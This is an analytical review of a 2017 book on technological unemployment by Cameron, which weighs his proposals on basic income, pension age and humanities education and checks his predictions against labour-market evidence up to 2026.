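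Cameron (2017) set out his objections to a universal basic income in UnHerd that September. He argues that a version favoured on the right would share out existing welfare spending equally, leaving disabled people and others with extra needs short of money. A version favoured on the left would be added to most existing benefits and be very expensive. He imagines unemployment of 35% and a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult, and objects that 65% of the money would go to people who don't need it.

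This overstates the waste. Among 100 adults, the payments come to $1.2 million a year. If the 65 who have jobs fund all of it through taxes, each pays about $18,500 and gets $12,000 back, a net cost of about $6,500. The 35 without jobs receive $420,000 in total, the same as if only they were paid the benefit. The higher taxes are still a drawback because they may discourage work. Campaigners would cover part of the cost with savings on welfare bureaucracy, according to a review published by LSE, and some propose much smaller sums. In *What Will We Do in the Post-Work Utopia*, Pfannebecker and Smith mention a British proposal of £3,692 a year. They accept that this may not keep most people from seeking other income.

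By 2021 Cameron was writing "I am no fan of universal income", chiefly because he thought the attention it received distracted people from the loss of routine and purpose. He may not have changed his mind, since a government can take a proposal seriously and still reject it. Some post-work writers also call universal income a distraction. But Calnitsky's point about freedom still applies. Although an income doesn't give anyone a purpose, it lets people refuse degrading work and spend their time on something else, much as a pension lets retired people volunteer. In *Playing by the Rules*, Skidelsky supports a guaranteed income for a related reason, that it could turn technological unemployment into leisure.

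Cameron's alternative in the September article is "Retirement Age Management". Governments would lower the state pension age when jobs became scarce, so that older workers retired and younger ones could have careers. He suggests that Britain might return women's pension age to 60 and aim to bring men's down to match. He writes that the United States should abandon its rise to 67 and consider moving to 62 in stages.

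Lowering the pension age would reduce unemployment less than he implies. Suppose there are equal numbers of people at every age, everyone wants a job from 20 to 67, and unemployment is 35%. If the pension age falls to 60 and younger people fill every job the retirees leave, unemployment drops only to about 24%. Reaching 5% would require a pension age of about 52. Younger people might not fill all those jobs, since employers could leave some empty or automate them.

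He also argues that state pensions cost about as much as unemployment benefits, so earlier retirement adds little to public spending if the retiree, or the person who takes over the job, would otherwise be unemployed. While jobs are plentiful, the retiree would otherwise be working and paying tax, so the pension is an extra cost. Cameron nevertheless suggests that governments immediately freeze planned increases in the pension age and perhaps begin to lower it. Freezing the age is a modest precaution, but lowering it is a gamble that jobs will become scarce, and would be politically hard to reverse.

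Earlier retirement also conflicts with Cameron's worry about routine and colleagues, because it takes both away from everyone over a certain age. Skidelsky (2012), in *Let's abolish retirement*, proposes spreading work and leisure across people's whole lives instead. If 65 people in every 100 work 40 hours a week, all 100 could work 26 hours. Nobody would lose a workplace, but people would need training for one another's jobs, and those already employed would lose pay unless someone made up the difference.

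### Education and individuals

The fourth preparation is to ready the workforce through new forms of education. Cameron (2017) expanded on his views about education in UnHerd that November. He attacks the "fetish" for STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and argues that the jobs most likely to survive have a high "human quotient". He says most students need a revival of the humanities and the arts.

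His evidence is Frey and Osborne's ranking of 702 occupations from least to most likely to be automated. Recreational therapists come first, healthcare social workers eighth and choreographers thirteenth, while welders are 598th and mathematical technicians 699th. A classifier assessed most of the occupations, although Cameron says the researchers assessed all 702 one at a time. It used measures the researchers had chosen because they thought machines were bad at things like caring for others. The ranking therefore partly rests on the assumption Cameron wants it to prove. It also does not favour the humanities as such, since therapists and social workers need professional training, and mechanical and civil engineers also rank as fairly safe.

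The book's first chapter gives a reason for doubt, since the sectors it covers include elder care, nursing and psychology, much the kind of work the article recommends.

Cameron's other argument for the humanities, that they help people use free time well, is better. He expects people to spend more years outside work whatever happens to jobs, if only because they live longer, and he cites a projection that up to two thirds of British babies could reach 100. He quotes Keynes's remark that leisure is "a longed-for sweet – until they get it". Schooling for leisure is useful whether or not full employment survives, so it meets the demand for a single approach better than retraining or earlier retirement does. The Pew Research Center respondents agreed that education was failing to prepare people for the change, but some wanted more engineers and others more creative thinking.

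Finally, in Jandrić's summary, individuals should embrace the challenge of technology and find ways to use it to serve humanity. In his preface, Cameron wonders which careers to suggest to his grandchildren. Writing for Christian readers in 2021, he proposes a "theology of retirement" and says churches should prepare for many more volunteers. That advice is practical for people who already have an income, but less so for those starting out. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who answered the Pew survey, thought the greater danger was "the job you will never be offered" because someone had designed it for a machine from the start. Since nobody is dismissed from such a job, a young person may not discover the loss until after choosing what to study.

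## Reception, and how the claims have held up from 2017 to 2026

### Reviews and endorsements

Few people reviewed the book, and several of those who did had free advance copies. Petar Jandrić wrote the best-informed review, a two-page piece in *Prometheus* that went online sixteen months after the book was published. He was co-editing a volume on education and technological unemployment and had reviewed more than twenty chapters for it. Jandrić found the sections on individual sectors "far too short to provide new insights into each field", though he thought together they helped readers notice what different occupations have in common. He also wrote that Cameron arrives "somewhat predictably" at his advice to plan for every serious possibility.

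Jandrić praises the treatment of the Luddites most warmly. Cameron is no Luddite but takes their arguments seriously, and Jandrić thinks a consensus can succeed only through dialogue with everyone involved. He may be right, but people who fear machines probably want to prepare already, and taking the Luddites seriously gives people like Cerf little reason to join them in preparing.

Staab (2018) reviewed the book in *Wer hat Angst vorm Eisenmann?* for the German sociology site Soziopolis. In his subtitle, he says that Cameron wants to teach us to fear robotisation. The wording echoes a Grimm fairy tale about a boy who sets out to learn what fear is, and it would suit either a favourable or a hostile review.

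Shorter notices disagreed about Cameron's refusal to predict. The reviewer in the Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee paper, found it refreshing that he "doesn't pretend to be a seer". (The reviewer also complains of platitudes from "the windbags of the World Bank", although in the preface the World Bank economists are the ones who offer none.) The blogger at Reading Glutton called the book a readable introduction that ends up "wishy washy" on its own questions. That criticism is unfair to the forecast, since nobody knew the answer in 2017, but it applies better to the advice, because readers need at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend on preparing.

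Readers of advance copies were just as divided. One of the six reviewers in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* called the book "a hodgepodge of anecdotes" but thought its call to prepare was crucial, while another "absolutely loved" it. The response also seems to have been small, though the available measures are crude. Only eleven NetGalley members rated the book, and the publisher's page for Jandrić's review at one point recorded 78 views and no citations.

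The endorsements are more flattering. The bookseller Powell's reprints four of them. Tom Standage calls a risk-based approach the best response, and Jennifer Light of MIT welcomes the book's reminder that the consequences of technology are not "unstoppable". Nagy Hanna, a former chief strategist of the World Bank, calls the book "a must-read for all who care about the future". Hanna's praise is an insider's opinion, since Cameron thanks him in the acknowledgements as a friend and colleague at his think tank with whom he had often discussed the subject.

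### Fleming's use of the book

Peter Fleming, the professor who pointed to the growth of call centres, cites the book twice in *Robots and Organization Studies* (2018), first for the possibility that driverless cars will help bring about a "jobless dystopia", and again for the claim that robots will soon do things nobody dreamt they could. He divides the field into optimists and pessimists, which leaves no place for Cameron, who says he doesn't know what will happen.

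Fleming explains the survival of bad jobs with what he calls "bounded automation", the idea that the price of labour, the balance of power at work and the nature of the task matter more than what a machine can do. In Delhi, a man dives into blocked sewers for £3.50 a day, which is cheaper than buying the machines that London uses. Airline pilots fly by hand for only about 5% of a short flight, and Boeing's technology chief said the company could solve the remaining technical problems but wondered whether passengers would board a plane with no pilot.

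The argument about power is less convincing. The operator of a Sydney container terminal automated it after a bitter dispute with dockworkers in 1998, and Fleming thinks militant unions invite automation. But he also thinks the London Underground still has drivers because their union is strong enough to stop the trains. If a strong union can explain both outcomes, the theory needs a way to predict which will occur.

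Fleming considers whether replacing a worker would be worth the money and the trouble, which the 47% estimate leaves out. He allows that a breakthrough could change everything "tomorrow" but thinks it unlikely. In Cameron's terms, Fleming puts the risk low, but he too recommends looking at a basic income and a three-day week.

### Employment, layoffs and pay

Cameron's survey reply, that machines would have displaced "far more" jobs than they created by 2025, is the easiest claim to test because it had a deadline. US unemployment was 6.6% when the survey closed. In November 2026 it was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), and employers had some 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2014. Nobody can separate the jobs that machines created or destroyed from all the others, so the survey question can't be answered exactly.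 But net losses large enough to count as "far more" should be visible in those totals, and they aren't, so the evidence counts against the reply.

Low unemployment can't refute the book's own claim, which is only about a risk, but nine years of plentiful jobs should lower anyone's estimate of that risk, by an amount that depends on the deadline. Take the 25% that Cameron supposes in his later CARE article. If the change was equally likely to come in any of the 50 years after 2017, should it come at all, then nine years without it reduce the chance to

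(0.25 × 41/50) / (0.25 × 41/50 + 0.75) ≈ 21%.

If the period is 15 years, the chance falls to about 12%, barely enough to justify a preparation that is worthwhile only above 10%. Cameron gives no period in the preface, so the evidence is not yet conclusive. The calculation also leaves out how much AI improved in those nine years, which is a reason to raise the estimate again.

Companies have attributed few layoffs to AI so far. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, out of roughly 1.7 million monthly dismissals nationwide for all reasons. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which gives some support to Cerf's argument that someone has to make the machines. Those jobs may last only as long as the building boom.

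The layoff count could be too high or too low. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), notes that some companies may blame AI for layoffs meant to undo over-hiring during the pandemic or free up cash for AI investments. But personnel managers told researchers that AI's effect is clearer in the hiring they avoid, which layoff counts don't include.

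Data on pay fit the preface's worry about the owners of capital better than data on employment do. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the year was on course to be the first below 50% since records began in 1929. This supports the direction of Cameron's warning but doesn't establish that automation is the cause, since trade, weaker unions and the market power of large firms can also reduce workers' share.

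### Drivers

Google's driverless cars have not become "the default" that Cameron predicted in the survey. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, and the trucking firm Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the US rose from about 1.7 million in May 2016 to about 2.0 million in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Teamsters, whom Cameron had imagined with no members in ten or fifteen years, still have more than a million, though many of them don't drive trucks.

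Uber's history shows one reason for the delay, which is that a firm with strong reasons to replace its drivers may still find the engineering too slow or too expensive. Fleming thought it no coincidence that Uber announced a serious investment in driverless cars while its drivers were organising, but the company sold that business to Aurora in 2020. The evidence so far suggests that driverless cars are spreading more slowly than Cameron expected. There are still too few of them to test the book's longer chain of effects, from car ownership to emergency rooms.

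### Young workers

The best evidence of disruption concerns people employers never hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the less exposed ones, after the researchers allowed for changes affecting whole firms. Employment among experienced workers held steady.

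Using a simpler measure and data to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put the gap at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. For every 100 young workers in each group in November 2022, there were about 89 in the more exposed occupations by June 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations therefore fell by about 11%, and about half the gap comes from growth in the less exposed ones.

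The government's household survey seems to show the opposite. SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Researchers working with the Budget Lab at Yale also found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.

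All three findings can be true. If one worker in ten in an occupation is aged 22 to 25, a 19% shortfall among them removes only about 2% of its jobs. The household survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer isn't counted in the unemployment rate for programmers. And if firms hire a 40-year-old programmer instead of a 23-year-old, the mix of occupations doesn't change. The survey and the Yale method are good at detecting mass displacement, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't find either, but poor at detecting a problem confined to beginners.

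The cause is harder to settle. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Rising interest rates may also explain it, since the Federal Reserve started raising them that March. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such explanations, according to SIEPR, the decline among beginners became notable only in 2024, by which time AI was better and more firms used it. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

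Those are good reasons to suspect AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. There is evidence of a gap, but not yet enough to determine how much of it AI caused.

If AI did cause the fall in young workers' employment, the damage differs from what Cameron expected, because experienced people in these occupations mostly kept their jobs, unlike workers in a rust belt. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge people can write down and teach, and worse at what they learn through practice. Customer service, Fleming's example of work that still needs a human voice, is one of the occupations where employment has fallen among young workers but not older ones. Employing fewer young workers now may leave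 employers short of experienced ones later.

Elsewhere there is little sign yet of severe upheaval. SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey saw any effect of AI on their employment, and gains were as common as losses. Some narrower markets have changed faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online platform where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. But a loss of that size in one market is far from a rust belt across hundreds of occupations. The record so far counts against a quick upheaval, but the 15 to 25 years Cameron mentions in the CARE article won't end until sometime between 2032 and 2042.

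### Political neglect

Cameron's complaint that leaders were "remarkable" for their absence from the discussion was fair to Mnuchin but too sweeping as a description of Washington. Steven Mnuchin's remark about 50 to 100 years, made in March 2017, two months before the book came out, strongly supported the complaint, but he had been Treasury secretary for less than six weeks. In December 2016 the outgoing Obama White House had published a report called *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. Cameron had dated his preface three months earlier, so he could not have cited the report there, but officials must have been working on it at about the time he made his complaint.

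Union attention has grown too. Highfield (2020), in *Don't fight robots, become one*, recalls speaking about robots and work at a House of Commons event that the union Prospect organised a few years earlier. His message was hopeful, much like the one Cameron heard from trade unionists. American unions have since become more combative. In 2023 California's legislature passed a Teamsters-backed bill to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed it. East coast dockworkers went on strike in 2024, partly over automation, and their contract restricts it until 2030.

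In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effect on work. The Census Bureau now surveys firms about AI, and in July 2026 the economist Bharat Chandar prepared slides titled *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026), which appear on a California state senator's website. Warnings have also become harder to dismiss as Luddite when they come from people who build AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

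Most of this official activity is measurement, and even that is incomplete. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that the effect of AI is difficult to isolate because natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal trends all affect the unemployment rate and benefit claims. The claim that leaders ignore the subject no longer holds in 2026, but the claim that they have not prepared for a lasting shortage of jobs has more support. Pensions are a clear example. Cameron suggested freezing the pension age, but Denmark's parliament voted in 2025 to raise it to 70 by 2040, and Britain began raising it from 66 to 67 in April 2026. With unemployment low and people living longer, both governments are planning for a shortage of workers.
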